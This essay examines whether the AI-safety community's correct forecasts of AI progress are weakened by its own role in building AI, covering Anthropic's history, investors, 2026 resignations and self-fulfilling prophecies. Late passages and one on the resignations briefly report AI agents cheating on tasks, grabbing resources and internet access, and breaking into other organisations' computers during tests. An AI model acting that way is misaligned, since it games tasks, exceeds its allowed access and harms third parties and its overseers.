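In 2025 Ellen argued in a long LessWrong post that Anthropic's leaders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". He objected to much of what they had done, including their lobbying and their work for the American military, but based his conclusion on their decisions to scale up GPT at OpenAI and then to start a competitor. He argued that each decision brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing else they did could make up for it.

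He also thought their reputation for safety had kept the people who should have opposed them from doing so. Anthropic's researchers, he argued, promoted their work on interpreting neural networks as progress on a problem they were making worse by building bigger networks, so supporters could believe that safety was keeping up. If Meta had done the same scaling, Ellen wrote, "we could at least know where we stand". He thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all followed the same pattern, in which the founders talk about danger, attract idealistic staff and donors, come to depend on a technology giant for computers, and end up racing.

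The best evidence for him is what early supporters thought they had heard. Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has released. Singh had the same impression, as did Gwern Branwen, who talked to Dario Amodei at some length in October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's for research but sell only its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first.

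For a time Anthropic behaved like that. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, and kept it for safety research. It began to sell access in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public had narrowed. A month later TechCrunch obtained a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic also predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models available.

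Some employees have said that holding back was never a commitment, only what the company was trying to do at the time. That may be literally true, but three well-informed people, two of them investors, understood holding back to be a policy, and the company seems to have done little to correct them. One LessWrong user who thinks it was probably good for Anthropic to push the frontier still concluded that its leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

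Ellen's argument about speed is weaker. Anthropic cannot have hastened GPT-3 or ChatGPT, because GPT-3 existed before the company did and OpenAI made ChatGPT without its help. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the boom might well have started a few months earlier, so the company probably slowed the public race slightly during its first two years. Its founders' work at OpenAI sped up the development of language models much more than anything they did in those two years.

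Anthropic has been a serious competitor since 2023. OpenAI and Google have usually matched its best models within months, which limits how far it can have moved the frontier by itself. Some of its researchers would also have worked for those rivals if Anthropic hadn't existed. But more competition makes companies hurry, and they use AI coding tools, Anthropic's speciality, to do AI research. A speed-up of several months by late 2026 seems a reasonable guess, and the coding tools could make it larger.

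The lobbying matters more to whether people should trust Anthropic. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so the state should not create an agency to set standards or enforce the requirement before any harm had occurred. Ellen answered that other industries have long had methods for testing dangerous products before sale. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic cautiously supported it, but the governor vetoed it. The bill's demands were light, so it probably would not have slowed AI much, but the episode is awkward for anyone who says that a careful company at the frontier will help to bring in regulation.

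### Tallinn's defence and Dai's refusal

Tallinn replied to Ellen in the comments. He said that critics often ask why he invests in AI if it worries him, and usually assume, wrongly, that it would come much more slowly if he did not. His defence had three parts:

1. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the worlds where he had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation.
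2. He gives more to AI safety when he is richer.
3. His donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his AI shares gain the most.

He had some inside knowledge on the first point. He believed the founders had chosen investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' demand for profit to shape their early strategy. He thought having investors known for caring about safety might have helped Anthropic to hire, but he was not sure.

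Tallinn's examples of easy fundraising were other companies started by people from OpenAI. The most famous of these raised billions after ChatGPT came out, when investors were desperate to get into AI, so they are weak evidence about 2021. Still, Anthropic's team had built GPT-3, and ordinary investors could have supplied $124 million, so Tallinn is probably right that the company could have raised the money without him.

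FTX's money would have been much harder to replace. In April 2022 few investors would have paid $500 million for non-voting shares in a company with 40 employees and no product. Without FTX's money, Anthropic would have had to train smaller models for a while or give another investor more control. But Google had invested about $300 million by early 2023, and many others wanted to invest after ChatGPT came out. FTX therefore sped up Anthropic's growth by a year at most, and the progress of AI as a whole by much less.

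The second and third parts of Tallinn's defence in effect describe the investment as insurance, which is reasonable up to a point. But he could have got much of the same protection by buying shares in Nvidia, which rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, and nobody would have taken that as an endorsement of Nvidia's safety plans. Anthropic's early shares gained far more, so the question was whether the extra money for safety work justified the endorsement. Tallinn discussed the investment at the time with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, and says he hesitated because it would signal approval.

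Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai is a computer scientist whose 1998 proposal for digital money was a forerunner of Bitcoin, and he has taken part in LessWrong since its beginning. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and its views on safety, or to get personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because he expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said about the company.

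Tallinn conceded that Dai's refusal pointed to a fair criticism, which he put in terms of functional decision theory, developed by MIRI's researchers. Under this theory, a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons in the same way. If each worried investor concludes that refusing is pointless because others would invest, they all invest, and their combined money may make a difference. Dai, who had worked on a closely related theory, replied that he had relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He said he was very confused about how to apply decision theories like these to people, and suspected that hardly anyone reasons similarly enough to oneself for them to apply, perhaps only one's copies in other possible universes.

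Dai's point about bias also applies to other people. Tallinn and Moskovitz have paid for a large part of the research, advice and campaigning on AI safety. Anyone who depends on their grants has some reason to soften criticism of Anthropic, which both men partly own, even if neither man ever asks for it. Newcomers to the field have heard colleagues say they hold back criticism for this reason, though that is hearsay and hard to check.

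### Careful people at the frontier

Employees defend Anthropic mainly by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI, so it had better be people who worry about it. Carlsmith's account of his move to the company is the frankest version of this defence, because he concedes so much to the other side. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He did not think Anthropic had an adequate plan, and the best one he could see was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem.

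Carlsmith joined anyway because he thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. An AI company can test its own models for dangerous abilities in ways that others copy, publish evidence of danger that outsiders could not gather, and support regulation when its rivals oppose it. Carlsmith thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. He added that his decision did not depend entirely on his judgement of Anthropic, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution.

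He responded to the usual objections to joining Anthropic. Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on restraining AI development from outside, and he answered that a pause only provides time, which someone has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He worried about losing his freedom to speak, so before joining he negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval on anything except his work there. He had no real answer to the objection about the concentration of talent at Anthropic, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet". He tried to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

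A LessWrong commenter made a more general case against Ellen, arguing that if people who care about the danger refuse to work on advanced AI, they mainly leave the work to people who do not care, and any delay is a smaller effect. This argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. A safety researcher who leaves may not be replaced by someone equally worried. But a researcher who makes models more capable speeds up the race however worried he is, and his worry helps only if it changes what the company does.

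Another employee, who joined in 2021, said that he had written down in advance what would make him quit. His list included a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what precautions the company must take before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Other users asked what could count as a violation if the company can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome, as they thought it had just done. That objection is hard to answer, because a promise to resign over violations restrains the company only if the policy stays the same.

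### The resignations of 2026

Coxon's career shows how the rationalist community's ideas could lead someone into the work the community feared. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and studied mathematics at Cambridge, and GPT-3 deeply impressed him. After university he joined London's rationalist scene and lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and events venue, at the same time as people who later worked in AI. He still identifies with rationalist thinking, though not with the polyamory or veganism common in the movement. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in May 2026, the latter partly because he thought Anthropic was more open about the risks. He worked on pretraining at both companies.

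He resigned on 8 September 2026, at 27, two months before he would have received his shares. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his announcement. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He was alarmed when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. He considered moving to safety work but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

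People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

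Goertzel thinks the public misunderstood Coxon's story. He says Coxon was a believer from the effective altruism (EA) movement who took jobs at the labs to change them, then timed his exit for the greatest effect with help from an organised network. He points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, which had reportedly received EA grants, and to a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, though he admits he could not confirm the amount. He is right that Coxon's fears came before his work at the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague, also encouraged Coxon to resign and helped spread his post.

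The rest of the theory fits the facts badly. Coxon posted from an account with fewer than a hundred followers, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who had never been among the loudest critics. Someone who had joined to restrain the labs is unlikely to have spent three years making their models more capable. Like many of his colleagues, he seems to have believed that governments would step in when necessary.

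Joe Benton, one of Coxon's Olympiad teammates, had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton 2026) describes colleagues who wanted to do right but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Benton blamed competition for making every company spend too little on safety, and did not single out Anthropic. He went to METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, because he thought the public would never demand restraint unless it could see what was happening inside the companies.

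On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, asked others to follow them. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026) is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admitted that he had ignored warnings for years because he needed to believe that his research was harmless, and suggested that they might be doing the same. In his view the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it had to win because only it would use the technology well.

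Bengio has an interest here, since he wants to recruit some of these people for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that they would lose by leaving. Leaving is therefore a difficult decision for a safety researcher such as Hubinger, whose successor might be less willing to tell the public that the company has no plan. The decision is easier for people who do the work Coxon did, because they are hard to replace. If they weren't, AI companies would not have needed to offer them enormous salaries for the past decade.

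## How far influence weakens the record of prediction

People who expected AI and feared it also helped to build it. When a forecaster helps to bring about an event, the event is weaker evidence of his judgement. How much weaker depends on what he forecast and how much he helped. The speed-ups in this table are rough estimates of how much later things would have happened without the people concerned.

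| Case | Kind of forecast or contribution | Strength of the evidence | Likely speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's warnings from 2000 | Broad forecast | Strong | Only through the founders they reached |
| Forum writers on neural networks before GPT-2 | Method forecast, which most of them missed | Strong | None |
| Alexander and Branwen on GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Method forecast, made after the first results | Strong | Little or none |
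| Cotra, Kokotajlo and others from 2020 | Dated forecasts | Fair, since friendly readers did much of the scoring | Little or none |
| DeepMind's first investors | Money and an introduction | Strong on what they did, weak on who else would have paid | About a year for DeepMind, much less for language models |
| The founding of OpenAI | Motive | Fair | A year or more for the company, less for language models |
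| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Money | Strong on the amount, weak on the effect | Several months at most, in either direction |
| Amodei's team and GPT-3 | Technical work | Fairly strong | Six to 12 months for GPT-3 |
| RLHF and the release of ChatGPT | Technical work | Strong on who did it, disputed on the effect | One to two months for the models after GPT-4, partly because of safety researchers |
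| Anthropic | People and money | Fair | A slight delay until 2022, then several months |

Adding up the last column would give too large a total, because the effects overlap and late starters can catch up.

The forecasters and the builders were mostly different people. Alexander and Branwen trained no large models, and Amodei's team published measurements rather than essays about the future. Amodei's access to Microsoft's chips doesn't make Branwen's essay on GPT-3 less impressive. But anyone who credits the community as a whole has to count everything it did, including building the models.

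### Merton's bank and Halley's comet

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the problem its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour that a sound bank cannot pay leads some depositors to queue for their money. The queue frightens others into joining, and within two days the bank really cannot pay. By contrast, astronomers' predictions do not change the orbit of Halley's comet. Merton used the phrase "reign of error" for what happens when the prophet then cites the result as proof that he was right from the start.

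Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposed a clearer test. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, gives her harder work and more encouragement, and sees her do well. The belief created this result if she would have done badly had the teacher thought her mediocre, but not if she would have done just as well. Biggs also required that someone involved wrongly think the belief only reflected reality. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to. Biggs did not count this case because the drivers know that is why they do it.

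The community's main belief, that machines could become very capable, does not fit Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it was true whatever anyone in 2000 thought. Not all members misunderstand their own role, either. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Habryka have argued about it in public for years. But Biggs's question about what would have happened otherwise is still the right one to ask about dates.

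Economists had long worried that forecasts of human behaviour could never be accurate, because people react to them. According to the history in *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting hopeless. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can still be accurate by finding a prediction that equals the result it will cause. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get 60% of the vote, some undecided voters join the winning side, and she gets 63%. If announcing 65% would have produced exactly 65%, that forecast would have been accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always make accurate predictions of this kind, but that they are often undesirable.

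Influence can also reward exaggeration. In a simple model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the chance of an event moves part of the way towards the published forecast:

new chance = αf + (1 − α)p

Here *p* is the original chance, *f* is the forecast and α is the forecaster's influence, between 0 and 1. If the original chance is 70% and α is 0.4, a forecaster who announces 70% changes nothing, while one who announces 100% raises the chance to 82%. A common penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On average the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.21 and the exaggerator's is 0.18, so the exaggerator looks like the better forecaster.

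*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that this problem is general. When a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, contest organizers can nearly eliminate the problem by changing how they penalize errors, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They cannot do so for questions with more than two possible answers, such as the year in which AI will reach human level.

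### What influence can and cannot make true

The community's influence hardly weakens its broad forecast that AI will become very powerful. The forecast has no date, so speeding up AI could make it come true only if nobody else would ever have built such AI. The influence does affect when people can check the forecast. Without the community's money and technical work, Yudkowsky's early warnings might have looked unproven for another year or two.

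Forecasting whether a method will work is much closer to predicting a comet, because investors cannot change whether a language model's error falls as the model grows. Biggs's example of an investment bubble shows the limits of what belief can do. After the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised people in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. He paid earlier investors with later investors' money, so faith in the scheme seemed justified for a while, but that faith never made the coupons profitable. Similarly, if scaling had not worked, OpenAI would have spent millions of dollars on a model barely better than GPT-2.

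In a 2022 argument with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander made a method forecast whose outcome he did not influence. GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another. According to *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved the problem easily. Alexander had no part in training GPT-4, and neither man's opinion could have affected its ability to add.

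However, investment can determine which of several workable methods succeeds first. Another approach might also have produced today's abilities with the same investment. So the success of language models is a fair test of whether scaling would work, but it doesn't show whether other methods would have worked too.

Influence weakens dated forecasts more, because progress depends on somebody paying for the computers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes sociologists who point out that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that help to fulfil the promise. The classic case is Moore's law, which predicted steady growth in the number of components on a chip. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chipmakers kept up with the predicted pace because they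 expected to fall behind if they did not, though the pace also had to be physically possible.

Yet influence probably did little to make the community's dated forecasts look more accurate. It mostly made AI arrive sooner, which helps the record only of people who expected AI early, and most of the community's errors came from expecting it too late. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a typical error in August 2025, when he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September. If the community had not sped AI up, his forecast and Cotra's would look slightly better.

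Influence also weakens the record only if it comes after the forecast. GPT-3 had been out for more than a year when Kokotajlo wrote his story in 2021, and for longer when superforecasters took part in the 2022 tournament. All of them could take it into account, regardless of who had sped up its development. The community's later influence probably changed the timing of progress by months, which can still matter when a forecast is close. Kokotajlo's forecast of chatbots in 2022, for example, came true with only a month to spare.

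A speed-up of a year or two also cannot explain the size of the errors on the other side. In a survey at the end of 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Forecasts of spending deserve the most suspicion because they can influence the people whose spending they predict. Investors could read Aschenbrenner's projection of investment in AI infrastructure and act on it, much as depositors acted on the rumour about Merton's bank. But one essay can have influenced only a small part of hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

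The belief that someone else would build powerful AI if they did not, which Altman and members of Amodei's team held, fits Merton's definition better than any forecast about technology. Branwen's evidence suggests that their rivals were much less eager than they supposed, but OpenAI's success then made the rivals eager. Merton gave the similar example of two countries that expect war and arm against each other, which helps to bring the war about. The belief about AI was not entirely false, since Google and Microsoft were already building larger models. But people who joined the race and now justify that by citing it as proof that it was inevitable are using evidence that they helped to create.

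### Forecasts from inside the labs

If influence could make dated forecasts come true, the people running AI companies should have the best forecasting records. They decide how much to spend and when to release a model, and they see results months before anyone else.

Amodei deserves credit for being right about GPT-3's result, but hardly any for being right about its date, because he could make sure that OpenAI trained a giant model in 2020. He could not guarantee that the model would be any good, and many colleagues were sceptical that the idea would even work, according to a passage from Karen Hao's book quoted by the blogger henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*.

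Private knowledge can also weaken the record. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. An employee who predicted that autumn that a much better model would appear in 2023 may already have been using it. Someone who made the same prediction from published papers showed much better judgement. Kokotajlo wrote his story a year before GPT-4 existed and was outside the AI companies, though he may have heard what people inside them expected.

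Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. They did better than the superforecasters, who underestimated progress the most, so inside knowledge seems to help forecasters a good deal. But company leaders had billions of dollars and their own laboratories and still could not reliably make AI advance on the schedule they had predicted, so it is hard to believe that essayists with neither could have done so.

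The leaders may also have had reasons to name early dates. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting predictions of AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. Altman announced in January 2025, for instance, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. This criticism is harder to make of Legg, who published his forecast for 2028 before DeepMind existed, when he had no company to promote. But he has since had more influence over when AGI arrives than almost anyone else in the community, so if his forecast proves right, it will be among the successes hardest to credit to foresight alone.

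### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much all this matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that a group judges technology well. A group that does would get a certain kind of forecast right 60% of the time, and a group that does not would get it right 20% of the time. The group makes such a forecast and it comes true. The reader should now believe that it judges well with probability

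(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56

Now suppose the group can influence the result, and this raises the chances of a correct forecast to 70% and 40%. The calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.49 = 0.43

The reader should still think better of the group than before, but only about half as much better.

The second pair of chances assumes that influence makes one in four of the forecasts that would otherwise have failed come true. Poor judges benefit more because more of their forecasts would have failed, so a correct forecast does less to distinguish them from good judges. Assuming a different amount of influence would change these chances.

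| Failing forecasts that influence rescues | Belief that the group judges well, after a success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| One in ten | 0.49 |
| One in four | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.36 |
| All | 0.30 |

A failed forecast lowers the reader's belief to 0.18 with or without the influence, because influence of this kind reduces both groups' failures by the same proportion. So when a community helps to shape events, readers should discount only its successful forecasts.

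One in four seems much too high for most AI forecasts by people outside the companies. Method forecasts belong near the first row, and dated forecasts made since 2020 probably belong between the first and second. A chief executive's forecast of his own company's next product belongs near the bottom.

### Trust, regret and distrust

Dylan Matthews trusts the community far more than he once did. In 2015 he attended an EA conference as a journalist and found people discussing AI when he had expected malaria and farm animals. He wrote in Vox that a movement capable of great good risked being distracted by a technology that did not exist. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. Eleven years later, he thinks that he was plainly wrong, and that these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested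 in it. He trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more", though he calls this a blunt rule and still doubts their more extreme economic forecasts.

His change of mind is reasonable, but some of his evidence is less independent than it looks. He recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who later shaped the personality of its model, Claude. He writes that their bet on AI succeeded. They were right that AI would matter, but they are important partly because they helped build it.

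In his reply, henryaj accepts that the community was right and argues that this may have been worse than being wrong. He compares its members with virologists who correctly warned that viruses could be very dangerous, then did laboratory work that may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. In his view, dangerous AI required RLHF, which made language models useful, and the scaling laws, which made it safe to invest in them, and people from EA supplied both.

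"Essential" is too strong. Supervised training could have produced a chatbot nearly as good, and researchers at Baidu had published similar scaling laws in 2017. He admits that all this might have happened anyway. But his main point still holds. Good judgement about what is possible does not guarantee good judgement about what to do, so someone can deserve full credit for a forecast and still regret acting on it.

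His best comparison is with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he thought Germany was working on one. His influence does not lessen the credit he deserves for the physics, since no government could have made a chain reaction work if he had been wrong, but it did affect when the bomb arrived. henryaj thinks the AI-safety community should have kept quiet for longer, because it is not obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models. Google and Microsoft did want to, though on a smaller scale than Amodei.

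Other readers of Matthews's essay doubt that the community changed much. One pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before most people had heard of AI safety. He suspected that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers dislike a product that nobody understands. He granted that the community had been right about progress, and even too pessimistic about it. Someone else answered that the stronger criticism was that the community had started the race earlier and made it go faster. The sceptic was mainly asking whether the community had made AI safer, and it could have failed at that while still speeding AI up.

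In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, the political journalist Josh Marshall calls the popular versions of rationalism, EA and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas". He is worried that so many people who warn about AI believe in them. But he says the absurdity of their philosophy does not show that AI is fine, and admits he lacks the background to judge the danger himself.

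Marshall and Matthews disagree mainly about how much to trust the group's judgment at the start. A reader who shares Marshall's opinion of the ideas might start with a 10% probability that the group judges well, instead of 30%. In the worked example, one successful prediction would raise this to 25% if the group had not influenced the outcome, and to 16% if it had. Such a reader would need several more successes to trust the group as much as Matthews does. It is fair to start lower, but views about what people owe to distant generations have little to do with predicting what a neural network will be able to do.

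In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) similarly accepts that people who work at the AI companies sincerely believe their warnings, but sees no reason why anyone else should. He gives little weight to how many people in the AI-safety community agree because, he says, practically all of them also belong to the rationalist community.

### Whether foresight and influence go together

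The community could have foreseen a great deal and influenced very little, just as astronomers predict comets without affecting them. That claim is harder to defend for someone who also credits the community with large good effects. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned people about AI and interested some of them in building it. Anyone who says the book changed the minds of the people it warned needs a reason to think it didn't influence those who became interested in building AI.

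It is less consistent to say, as some hostile critics would like to, that the community was wrong about AI and also caused the boom. If Musk and Altman had put their money into something impossible, they would have lost it. Landau-Taylor's argument that the warnings inspired people to build AI works only if the warnings were right about what could be built. A large influence on a technology that works therefore implies some foresight about it, at least among the people who had the influence.

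### From progress to danger

Being right about progress somewhat supports the community's warnings, because AI would have to become very capable before it could cause the catastrophe the community fears. But that support is limited. Suppose someone in 2015 put the chance of very powerful AI in the coming decades at 50%, and the chance of catastrophe if it came at 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe was then 10%. If progress since then has made that person certain that very powerful AI will come, the overall chance rises to 20%. It cannot rise further without evidence about how dangerous such AI would be, including whether its goals will conflict with people's and whether anyone could stop it.

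In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) doubts that AI will soon improve itself at great speed and transform the world within a few years. But he thinks that the people who expect this seem to have a better forecasting record than many of their critics, and that the best arguments against them concern the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. He adds that none of those arguments is conclusive, so governments should allow for the possibility that these people are right.

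Alexander's dispute with Pinker is partly about this step from progress to danger. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander's answer relied heavily on Pinker's poor predictions about GPT models, which is a fair reply to Pinker's claim that intelligence cannot simply keep increasing but does not make the paperclip scenario more likely.

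A good record of prediction also doesn't lead to any particular estimate of the danger. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between one in five and one in three. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo says about 80%, and that Christiano has given even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. All three were right about important parts of how language models would develop. Kokotajlo was also much better at predicting technology than politics, and whether AI proves catastrophic will depend partly on what governments do.

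Experts outside the community provide some support, though it may not be fully independent. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. That counts against Karpf's suggestion that only rationalists are worried. But the community spent twenty years publicising the danger, and if some of those researchers took their estimates from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, the survey partly repeats the community's own opinion.

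The behaviour of AI systems is better evidence than anyone's opinion of them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name, reports that over the summer groups of AI agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access, and that some hacked other companies. This behaviour fits the old argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources, and people can take this evidence seriously without trusting the community's judgement. It is still far from showing that a more capable system would kill everyone.

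The community may have influenced even this evidence. Language models are trained on text that includes decades of essays and stories about machines that deceive their makers, and they could in principle learn to deceive from these warnings. But training that rewards high scores seems a simpler explanation for cheating on tasks.

Warnings of disaster will also be harder to score than forecasts of progress, because a warning can change people's behaviour so that it does not come true. Merton, in a footnote, called this a "suicidal prophecy", the counterpart to a self-fulfilling one. A traffic forecast can prevent a jam by leading drivers to avoid the road, and the community's warnings are meant to work the same way. If companies and governments take strong precautions and nothing terrible happens, Yudkowsky's admirers will say that people listened in time, and Pinker's admirers will say that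 there was never much to fear.
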